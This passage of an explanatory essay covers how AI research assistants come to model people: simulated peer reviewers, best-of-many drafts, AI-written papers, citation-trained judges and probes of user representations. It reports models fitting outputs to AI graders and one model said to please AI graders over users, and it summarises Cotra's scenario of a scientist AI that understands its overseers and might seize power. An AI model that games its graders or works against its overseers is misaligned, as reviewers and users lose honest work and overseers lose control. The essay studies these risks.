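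The simulated reviewer scored CycleResearcher's best drafts well above accepted conference papers, while the experts scored them below the average ICLR submission, which had received 5.5. The simulated reviewer's scores were 2.2 points higher than the experts' for these drafts, but only 0.7 points higher for The AI Scientist's papers. Strict experts may explain some of the 2.2-point gap, but their strictness should have lowered The AI Scientist's scores too. The extra 1.5 points probably come from fitting CycleResearcher's papers to this particular reviewer, though ten papers of each kind are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

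Most of that fitting seems to have happened after training. Reinforcement learning raised the average simulated score only from 5.12 to 5.36, while picking the best of 100 drafts raised it to 7.02. Anyone with a simulated reviewer can pick drafts this way, even if the model writing them has never trained on a review. The experts didn't score any drafts that hadn't been picked, so it is unclear whether picking improved the papers.

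The simulated reviewer was quite accurate on human-written papers. It predicted 74 percent of ICLR's decisions correctly, compared with 75 percent for an individual human reviewer. Its scores were also about 27 percent closer than an individual's to those of the other reviewers, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because middling scores are seldom far off. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tried giving every paper a score of 2.5 out of 5. This missed the human average by 0.68 points, compared with 0.65 for the best of their language models.

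### AI-written papers before human judges

Human reviewers have accepted a few AI-written papers. They accepted Sakana's workshop paper in 2025, and then one by Intology's system Zochi at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The paper at ALIFE 2026 followed. These cases show that an AI-written paper can pass review, but they are little evidence of how often one would.

The developers chose what to submit, and review outcomes are partly random. In the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and a paper that one committee had rejected still had roughly a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other. If three papers each have that chance, the probability that at least one is accepted is $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39 percent. The probability is much higher at a workshop that accepts most of its submissions.

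Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *LLM-REval*. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write a paper on each one's keywords. As in CycleResearcher, the system predicted its results instead of running experiments. A second system then reviewed both sets. It gave the AI-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. It accepted 78 percent of the AI-written papers and 49 percent of the human ones.

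Human annotators mostly disagreed with the AI reviewer. Li and Gu's team showed them the 15 pairs in which it had most strongly preferred the AI-written paper. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57 percent of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33 percent. Fifteen pairs can't establish whether the human-written or AI-written papers were better overall.

The AI reviewer had earlier done reasonably well on 100 other papers, all written by people. It predicted 74 percent of the decisions correctly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 is none. But it was a poor guide to human verdicts when the papers came from another language model. A developer who checks a simulated reviewer only on papers by people would miss this problem.

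It also kept rejecting some human papers through five rounds of revision. ICLR's reviewers had given those papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. The papers it scored low were disproportionately about risks, biases and limitations. A writer trained to please such a reviewer would probably learn to avoid critical work, although nobody had decided there should be less of it.

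Revising a paper to please the reviewer sometimes improved it. Annotators compared the low-scoring AI-written papers with their revisions and found improvement on 81 of the 174 criticisms that changing the text could address.

### A model of people or of other language models

A writer that scores well with a simulated reviewer may have learned what researchers value or what language models favour. Rewriting experiments help distinguish these possibilities because they change the text but not the science.

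In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, without any new experiments. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. They rose with reviewers from two companies, including one that had supplied none of the rewriting models.

Hatzel and colleagues ran a larger test on 984 papers and got a weaker result. They allowed only cosmetic edits, over ten rounds, and also had the AI reviewer score the unedited papers repeatedly to see how much its scores varied on the same text.

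| Treatment | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Instructions modelled on Baumann's | 31% | 25% |

Much of the movement was therefore noise. Cosmetic edits had a small effect beyond the noise, but the instructions modelled on Baumann's had no effect that the team counted as significant. Permission to invent evidence didn't clearly help either, perhaps because the invented evidence contradicted the rest of the paper. Neither study gave the rewritten papers to human reviewers, and some of the edits may have made papers clearer, which people would like too.

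Agreement between reviewers is more informative. Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers' scores in that sample had a correlation of only 0.14 with one another, so an AI reviewer predicted a human's score about as well as a second human would have.

The first figure is the odd one. Suppose that a paper has some quality to which every reviewer responds, and that reviewers otherwise disagree at random. Let $h$ be the correlation between that quality and a human's score, and $a$ the correlation between it and an AI reviewer's score. Two humans then agree at $h^2 = 0.14$, and a human and an AI reviewer at $ah = 0.15$. Two AI reviewers should agree at

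$$a^2 = \frac{(ah)^2}{h^2} = \frac{0.15^2}{0.14} \approx 0.16.$$

They actually agreed at 0.49. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of their agreement comes from something they share with each other but not with people, such as similar training data.

This matters most when someone optimises against an AI reviewer. The draft that the reviewer scores highest out of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average draft. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain with any other judge is 2.5 times the correlation between the two judges' scores. That is about $0.49 \times 2.5 = 1.2$ standard deviations with another AI reviewer and about $0.15 \times 2.5 = 0.4$ with a human, so the writer has fitted its work to language models about three times as closely as to humans.

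AI reviewers also complain about different things than human reviewers do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with the human reviewers of 898 papers. Nearly all the models criticised unclear writing less often than people did, and several criticised missing replication details more often. Their scores also varied a lot. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers up to 2.4 points above the human average, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below it. A writer trained against one of these models would learn that model's habits.

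Reviews collected from a real conference can no longer be assumed to be written by humans. A detection program classified 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Developers who trained a simulated reviewer on those reviews would be partly modeling language models while believing they were modeling researchers. General-purpose assistants may already have a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and bad at working out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the result one would expect from training against AI graders.

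### Persuading a stranger

Reviewers at the large machine-learning conferences are usually anonymous, so an author writes for a typical reviewer. This is probably not a serious handicap, because the best evidence, which comes from politics, suggests that persuasion mostly doesn't depend on knowing the individual.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues describe three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one percentage point to that shift. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and choosing better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent.

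The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims the models made explained 44 percent of the variation in how persuasive they were. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The study in which GPT-4 out-argued people with the help of personal data seems to suggest the opposite, since without the data its advantage over human opponents was too small to distinguish from chance. But the study had only 900 participants, and a study that small can easily overestimate an effect of this kind. The later experiments were more than eighty times as large.

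These results don't show that persuasion is possible without any human model, because part of the training used a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade people most. This second model is an evaluator model of the public and contains nothing about the individual beyond the conversation. CycleResearcher's simulated reviewer similarly represents ICLR reviewers in general. Withholding personal data from a research assistant would protect the user's privacy but probably leave the assistant with most of its ability to persuade.

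It is harder to say whether extra information would sway expert reviewers as it swayed the public. An expert knows what evidence a claim needs, can take days over a paper, and may become suspicious of one crammed with results. Each additional claim also gives her more to check. But reviewers have little time and often can't see the data, so many claims go unchecked. The experiments included no expert reviewers, and a conversation about politics differs a good deal from reading a paper, where the reader gets no replies. Personal information probably plays a small role in reviewing too, since anonymity removes most of it.

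### Learning from citations

Reviewers judge completed work, but someone must first choose a question. The research community can take years to judge that choice, and citations are one record of its judgment.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They then trained a language model, the judge, to predict which paper that was. The judge reasoned about the two titles, abstracts and dates before answering, and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

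The team showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The larger of the team's two main judges improved on every test.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
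| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Smaller sets of pairs, matched by author and institution or by topic, showed gains of 8 to 12 points, so the judge wasn't relying only on famous names or fashionable subjects. It seems to have learned something fairly general about what researchers like to read and use.

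Whether that amounts to taste depends on what citations measure. Tong's team defines potential impact as the number of citations a paper can expect, so the judge is right by definition whenever it predicts them. But researchers also cite papers for being convenient, well known or wrong. Citations don't always match reviewers' opinions, either. Baumann and colleagues cite a follow-up of accepted NeurIPS papers that found no correlation between their review scores and later citations. Tong's judge did predict ICLR scores well, but it compared pairs of submissions, and telling a weak paper from a strong one is easier than ranking papers that have all passed review.

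The team then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator receives a published paper and proposes $G$ follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j),$$

where $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $o_i$ to idea $o_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. An idea that wins three of four comparisons gets 0.75. No idea has to have a correct score, because the judge only has to say which of two is better.

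After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, as judged by a majority vote of three other language models. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The team also trained a generator using an ordinary language model that had not learned from citations as the judge, and that generator's ideas won 73 percent of the time. An untrained generator would win about half the time, so training with the ordinary judge was enough to gain 23 of the 31.5 points, and learning from citations added the other 8.5. Because the final raters were also language models, much of the improvement may lie in producing ideas that language models rate highly.

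### Following scientists and avoiding them

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, used a much simpler model of scientists to predict discoveries. The model includes only who has worked on what, and with whom, and has no information about what scientists find interesting or well written.

Suppose the aim is to find materials that are ferroelectric, meaning that an electric field can reverse their natural polarisation. The program takes a random walk through the published papers:

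1. It starts from the word "ferroelectricity" and picks a random paper that mentions it.
2. From that paper it picks either a material or an author.
3. It picks another paper that mentions that material or has that author, and repeats the process.

When the walk steps through an author, it imitates how ideas travel. A researcher who studies ferroelectricity and once worked with lead titanate is more likely than her colleagues to wonder whether that material is ferroelectric. If she writes a paper with someone who has worked on sodium nitrite, she may wonder about that too. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much more likely the walk is to pick a material than an author.

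The program treats each walk as a sentence, deletes the authors' names, and learns a list of numbers for every material and property, so that those appearing on the same walks have similar lists. It then predicts that the 50 materials with lists most similar to the one for "ferroelectricity" will turn out to be ferroelectric. The authors still influence these predictions because they determined which materials appeared together on the walks.

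For materials and most diseases, Sourati and Evans gave the program only papers from before 2001 and checked its predictions against later papers. For COVID-19, the cut-off was the start of 2020. They compared the program's precision, the share of its predictions that came true, with that of programs using only the content of papers.

| Prediction | What made it come true | Reported gain in precision |
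|---|---|---|
| Materials with one of three electrical properties | Scientists published the finding | About 100% |
| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | Curators recorded a link between drug and disease | 43% |
| Therapies and vaccines for COVID-19 | Somebody registered a clinical trial | Up to 400% |

For COVID-19, up to 38 percent of the predictions were in trials within a year, against 10 percent for the content-only program. That is 3.8 times as many, so "400 percent" overstates the difference. One successful prediction was the hormone progesterone. Hardly any papers connected it with coronaviruses before 2020, but the walks often linked the two through research on immunity and sex differences. Researchers later noticed that fewer women than men were dying, which led them by much the same path to two trials.

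Information about authors doesn't account for all of these gains. In the materials test, a walk that ignored authors still clearly beat the content-only program, which had learned from whole abstracts. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts made that program's predictions worse. Author information helped most where there were few papers. The drug comparison is cleaner, since the two programs were otherwise the same, and it produced the smallest gain.

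In all of these tests, a prediction counted as correct when scientists published or tried what was predicted. A material that would have worked counted as a miss if nobody examined it, and a drug counted as a hit once it entered a trial, even if it helped no one. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, entered many trials in 2020, so a program that predicted it would have scored a success, although the drug turned out not to help patients in hospital. The large gains are therefore evidence that the program predicts what scientists will do. It also predicted who some of those scientists would be, since 40 percent of the 50 authors it ranked as most likely to find new ferroelectric or thermoelectric materials did so within a year.

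The same information can also send research to places where scientists aren't looking. Sourati and Evans gave each hypothesis two scores, one for how plausible the literature makes it and one for how far it lies from the people who might think of it. In outline, the program ranks hypotheses by

$$(1 - |\beta|) \times \text{plausibility} + \beta \times \text{distance}.$$

If $\beta$ is negative, the program imitates scientists by favouring hypotheses that many of them are in a position to imagine. If it is zero, only plausibility counts. If it is positive, the program favours what Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses, which are plausible but which few scientists are in a position to imagine. At $\beta = 1$, plausibility no longer counts, and the program's suggestions can be absurd.

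Later publications are a poor test of these hypotheses, which are meant to be ones that nobody is about to publish. Scientists did reach some of them, but took longer, as expected. For about 45 percent of the properties, Sourati and Evans could instead use a test such as calculating from physical theory how well a material turns heat into electricity. With $\beta$ between about 0.2 and 0.3, scientists were unlikely to reach the hypotheses soon, but the hypotheses still scored well. For many properties, their average score was higher than that of the discoveries scientists had published.

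These scores are calculated rather than measured in a laboratory, and for diseases they only show how close a drug's target proteins are to the disease's proteins in a network of protein interactions. But they are closer to an independent test than anything else in this line of work, because the program hadn't learned from them and they don't depend on which materials scientists chose to study. They also suggest that a model of people can help find what people have overlooked, provided that the findings are judged by something other than people's approval.

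### Judging research proposals

The ability to predict citations would be more useful if it also worked on proposals, before anyone had spent months on the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in AI safety, where researchers often have no automatic way to tell whether work has succeeded.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, little more than chance. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher about which proposal was better an estimated 77 percent of the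 time.

The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. That is hard to distinguish from luck, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models choosing at random would probably also have scored about 60 percent. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort, and it rose similarly when the model scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it did somewhat better than guessing.

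The models' errors reflected a habit of checking whether a text answers the question. That habit usually serves users well, but here the researchers cared about something else. Baig and colleagues had generated each proposal from a question, and had told both people and models not to dwell on how well the proposal answered it. When two proposals came from the same question, the models' stated reasons still relied on that question 42 percent of the time. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

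General ability doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance on *TASTE*. The test is too small to rank the models, though, because random guessing on 92 pairs can easily score ten percentage points above or below 50%.

Several differences could explain why citation prediction and *TASTE* seem to disagree. Tong's judge had 720,341 training examples, while the models in *TASTE* had at most a few. Citations combine the choices of many researchers, while each *TASTE* label comes from one person. Published abstracts also report results, which proposals can't include. A single model wrote all the *TASTE* proposals, which removes many of the differences in style and quality that might help identify a good paper. Results vary even among citation tests.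 *TastyBench* found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gain citations.

The labels in *TASTE* may not capture good judgment either. A model that scored 100 percent would be very good at predicting what ten researchers thought after a short discussion. One reader of the paper estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that they or the models could form a considered opinion that quickly.

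Language models show a related weakness when judging machine learning proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to its summary, language models were persistently too optimistic about the proposals. An assistant with this bias would spend its user's time and computing budget on ideas that reviewers would recognise as flawed.

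Carrying out a proposal is the surest way to judge it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to ideas from either experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had scored the language model's ideas higher as proposals. After the projects were finished, the scores of those ideas fell much more than the experts' did, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Training the language model on the proposal scores would have rewarded it for ideas that looked better than they were.

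## How training gives an assistant models of people, and whether that can be avoided

Developers who train a model on review scores or citations know they are teaching it about scientists. But a research assistant also learns about people from training with other purposes, and it learns more once someone uses it.

### The ways in

Pretraining comes first and probably contributes the most to an assistant's models of people. A model predicts the next sentence of a referee's report better if it has information about what referees object to, and the next line of a quarrel better if it has information about what each person thinks the other knows. Nobody has to label this information, because people reveal so much about themselves and each other in what they write.

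Ratings add information about what people approve of. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, point out that the usual method trains a single reward model for everybody, which in effect assumes that all users have the same preferences. Their alternative adds a summary of each user, so it also teaches a model how raters differ, whereas the usual method teaches it only about raters in general.

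How much the ratings can reveal about the raters depends on how far the facts of the subject already settle them. Suppose a rater compares two answers and prefers the more correct one 90 percent of the time. For someone who knows which answer is more correct, the uncertainty left in her verdict is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

Ten thousand such comparisons can therefore carry at most roughly 4,700 bits of information about raters, beyond what they carry about the facts, and some of that will be noise. The limit rises to 10,000 bits if the two answers are equally correct and differ only in style, and falls to zero if a program marks the answers by a fixed rule.

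Making better use of ratings may require even more information about the people who give them. If the hydrologist approves a script because she wrongly believes that it kept the floods, her approval is a poor guide to what she wants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, so that developers can interpret their feedback correctly. This might reduce the harm from misleading outputs, but it requires a more detailed model of the evaluator.

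The assistant gets the remaining information during use, from stored conversations and documents. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's input and keeps memory files that accumulate facts about her. An agent can also find a name in a code repository's settings, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style.

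None of this changes the model's parameters, but it combines with what the model learned in pretraining. When given a name and job description, Claude could recall specific achievements of 61 to 71 percent of famous users.

### Marking the answer or marking the reasoning

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah distinguished feedback on results from feedback on process. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, as when a laboratory scores a predicted protein shape against a measurement. But if a biologist also marks each step of the reasoning as sensible or silly, her marks depend on how she thinks. Shah's explanation was that nobody has a correct rule, independent of people, for judging how to reason about a problem, so people have to use their own habits.

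He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people tenfold in a system for physics, but raise it by only 1 percent in a system for sales or marketing. (He admitted to making up the first number.) Both systems could gain the same amount of information, because the physics system starts with much less. If it went from 10 units to 100 and the sales system went from 9,000 to 9,090, each would gain 90. Garrabrant suspected that process feedback could bring a system closer to manipulation even where it added little information overall.

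Formal mathematics is a partial exception to Shah's claim. Developers could reward every step that Lean's kernel accepts without teaching the model anything about people. But the kernel accepts any valid step, whether promising or pointless. A mathematician who labels the promising ones is teaching the model how mathematicians work.

Giving up process feedback would reduce safety, because someone who scores only results may not notice that a system reached them by cheating. Several plans for supervising very capable AI also depend on process feedback, including debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Garrabrant guessed that supporters of these plans would lose interest in versions without it, and Shah agreed.

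### Cotra's scientist model

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that a sufficiently capable scientific AI would come to understand its overseers very well. She imagined a company called Magma that trains a "scientist model" called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma next uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles and games to software and business advice. People score many of the attempts, but some tasks use an automatic measure, such as the score in a game.

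According to Cotra, a model could memorise all the wedding announcements in the *New York Times* if it had to predict nothing else. Predicting many kinds of text very accurately takes more than memorisation or crude statistics, so training pushes the model towards more general knowledge, including intuitive psychology. Human ratings then provide evidence about what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Alex can also read about all of this. Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research, so Alex has to know how developers train and test models, and it could easily use that knowledge to work out its own situation.

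She compared Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays.

Cotra expected developers who want a good assistant to teach Alex that it is a machine-learning model whose job is to be helpful, rather than hide this from it. Even if Magma censored the most obvious evidence, Alex could draw the same conclusions from less obvious clues, since it is clever enough to do frontier science. Removing every clue would "dramatically curtail its economic value".

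Her argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that they take only basic precautions against a takeover by AI, and that this kind of training eventually produces a model that can advance science by itself. She adopted the first two assumptions for the sake of discussion, not because she believed them. They matter most for her larger conclusion that such a model would probably try to seize power. What Alex learns about people depends mainly on the third, although a company that wasn't racing might be more willing to pay for censorship.

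Training in 2026 broadly resembles Alex's. Developers still start with human text and then use reinforcement learning, with scores from people and programs, and the resulting agents can do some research tasks. Cotra expected developers to supply information about people, and that prediction has held up well. Claude Code's memory files exist for that purpose, and Omakase and ToM-SWE were designed to model projects and users. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving agents a "mental world model" of what users believe and intend, so that they can offer help before being asked.

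Cotra's scenario differs from current practice in other ways. Research groups in 2026 often divide work among many agents, and people still set the priorities. Programs can score much of the work in mathematics and coding, so those tasks may teach a model less about raters than Alex's tasks would. Cotra described Alex's single training run as a simplification and expected real development to be more gradual. She also allowed that many specialised systems, each poor at planning outside its own field, might together do what Alex does. Her argument gives no reason to expect a protein-folding program to learn about human psychology.

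Some of these routes are much easier to close than others. A user can delete memory files in seconds. Developers can replace human raters with a program wherever a program can recognise a good answer. Pretraining text is harder to deal with, because filtering it or training in simulations instead could leave an assistant without much of what it needs to follow instructions.

### What an agent's choices reveal

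Cotra's argument is incomplete, since a model might have plenty of evidence about people and learn little from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from what an agent can do, and proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

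The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

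The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, it must satisfy the regret bound

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of behaving and $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

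An outsider can recover a transition probability by giving the agent goals that force a choice and watching which option it takes. Suppose a researcher approves a certain kind of graph 70 percent of the time, and the agent has to show her ten of them. Before it starts, it must commit to getting either at most $r$ approvals or more than $r$. The chance of at most six approvals is 35 percent, so with $r = 6$ the best agent chooses "more than six". The chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so with $r = 7$ it chooses "at most seven". If she approved only 40 percent of the graphs, the agent would switch between $r = 3$ and $r = 4$ instead. An outsider who has never met her can therefore estimate her approval rate from the point where the agent switches.

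An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. Richens and colleagues proved that, if the true probability is $p$, the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}.$$

Showing a graph and getting a response takes two steps of the goal, and the initial choice takes one more. With an approval rate of 70 percent, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Graphs shown | Depth of the goal | Error with a perfect agent | Error with $\delta = 0.5$ |
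|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 201 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1.4 points | 2 points |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore contain accurate information, even if it does only half as well as possible. Its information about rare events can still be poor, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a tiny probability.

Real agents often fail completely at some goals, which breaks the regret bound. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The team still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

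The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only have to bring about the right outcome with their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from its choices. A short-sighted assistant could still have a human model in the sense that matters here, because knowing which of two graphs the researcher would prefer is already information about her.

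The original proof covers agents that see the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For randomised agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could make every choice by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

The result for agents with a restricted view is surprising because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. But the goals in the proof don't require the agent to find its way anywhere. If it moves at random, it will eventually reach the state where the next trial takes place, and it isn't penalized for being slow. It only has to know which of two outcomes is more likely, which is the information the proof recovers. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized.

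He also found that much simpler choices are enough. The outsider can offer the agent several approvals or several rejections in a row. If the researcher approves 70 percent of the graphs, a perfect agent prefers three approvals in a row (a 34 percent chance) to one rejection (30 percent), but prefers one rejection to four approvals in a row (24 percent). From these two choices, the outsider can infer that her approval rate is between about 68 and 72 percent.

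### When the environment contains a researcher

A research assistant might have to persuade the chemist to accept a corrected graph, then get her co-author's agreement, and then answer a reviewer's objection. All three people's responses are part of its environment. If it does well at enough goals of this kind, its choices must contain information about how likely people are to give different responses to what it sends them. The exception is when the facts of the subject already determine the responses. For example, if an assistant works for someone who approves every correct graph and no others, knowing chemistry is enough.

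Agents with purely technical goals also encounter people, since staff at companies such as OpenAI often intervene during longer tasks. An agent planning such a task can do better if it has information about when someone will intervene.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a full model of anyone's psychology. The chemist's approval rate doesn't include her reasons for approving, her fears or what she would say about her children. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information such as this rate, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't imply that a system models people if its goals never depend on them. For example, a program that only has to steer a simulated fluid only needs a model of the fluid.

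The chemist also doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. *MetaMind* (2026) notes that an environment with several decision-makers keeps changing because each of them adapts to the others. After a bad graph fools the chemist, she will look at graphs differently, so the transition probabilities change. Counting her memory as part of the state could make them constant again. But once she had read a result, the agent could never return to the states from before she read it, and the theorem requires that it can.

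An assistant with thousands of users comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because it will nearly always have another user who is a chemist and hasn't seen the graph. The theorem therefore gives more support to the claim that an assistant models people in general than to the claim that it models one particular person.

What the goals refer to also matters. Developers can reward an assistant when the chemist clicks "approve", but they usually can't observe whether she has understood. Cifuentes shows that an agent whose goals concern only its observations may not need to know the underlying state. An assistant with such goals could learn to predict her approval very well while containing little information about her understanding.

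### Looking for the user inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for information about users in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the user from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the activations.

Probes that predict a user's attributes from a model's activations are weaker evidence that the model represents its user than their accuracy suggests. Probes published in 2024 predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the conversations, without using the language model, and it reached 92 to 98 percent. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes,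 so the words alone were enough to predict them. Garg concludes that the probes can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

He proposes reading every probe's score against a floor, which is what the surface of the text already reveals, and a ceiling, which is what anyone could predict from the full input:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

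A probe for whether statements are true, trained on comparisons of numbers, scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations. Predicting from the wording alone scored 0.49, so the probe closed 94 percent of the gap between that and a perfect score of 1. The same score for a probe of a user's education means almost nothing, because the wording alone predicts education about as well.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports a less successful test, this time of users' tastes. A language model processed written profiles of 1,500 people, who had mostly reviewed romance, crime or action. A probe identified the favourite genre 44.9 percent of the time, whereas always guessing romance would have been right 53 percent of the time. The model grouped the profiles by their wording instead of by what people liked. Editing a profile moved its representation smoothly,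 and without comparing the groups with the reviews, researchers might have mistaken this for a change to a user model.

Changing a model's activations and observing the effect gives better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. Using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts, they had each model answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including education, sophistication of reasoning and preferred kind of evidence. The answers are the model's guesses and may be wrong.

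The team then trained a small add-on that compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers and writes them into a second copy of the model. This copy receives the question but not the conversation, so it can reproduce the guesses only if the 128 numbers contain the information needed. The team then shifted these numbers toward a different guess, for example from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 percent of the answers, while shifting the original activations changed 21 percent and a random shift of the same size changed 13 percent. In the other two models, the advantage over shifting the original activations was smaller, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

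The edits were imprecise, since they also changed about 37 percent of the answers about other attributes. The team had also trained the add-on to influence these multiple-choice answers, so its advantage over an untrained method isn't surprising. Edits also changed a film recommendation and the main character of a story, but these are individual examples. Even so, the experiment shows that these networks contain information about the user in a form that can affect what they write, which a probe alone can't show.

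Holmov and colleagues also found that an artificial set-up can give misleading results. In Llama, probes trained on planted cues, such as a sentence stating the user's gender, scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar examples but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the model's guesses from natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both.

Much larger models also respond to who the user is. Zhong's team tested Claude with 280 user identities on tasks whose answers had nothing to do with the user. When the user was one of 70 well-known people in AI, Claude graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale than it did for ordinary users, and was 1.5 percentage points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Invented people with the same employers had a smaller effect in the same direction.

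Naming particular individuals had the largest effects. Naming Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered by 5 points Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said. Her name also lowered this confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies.

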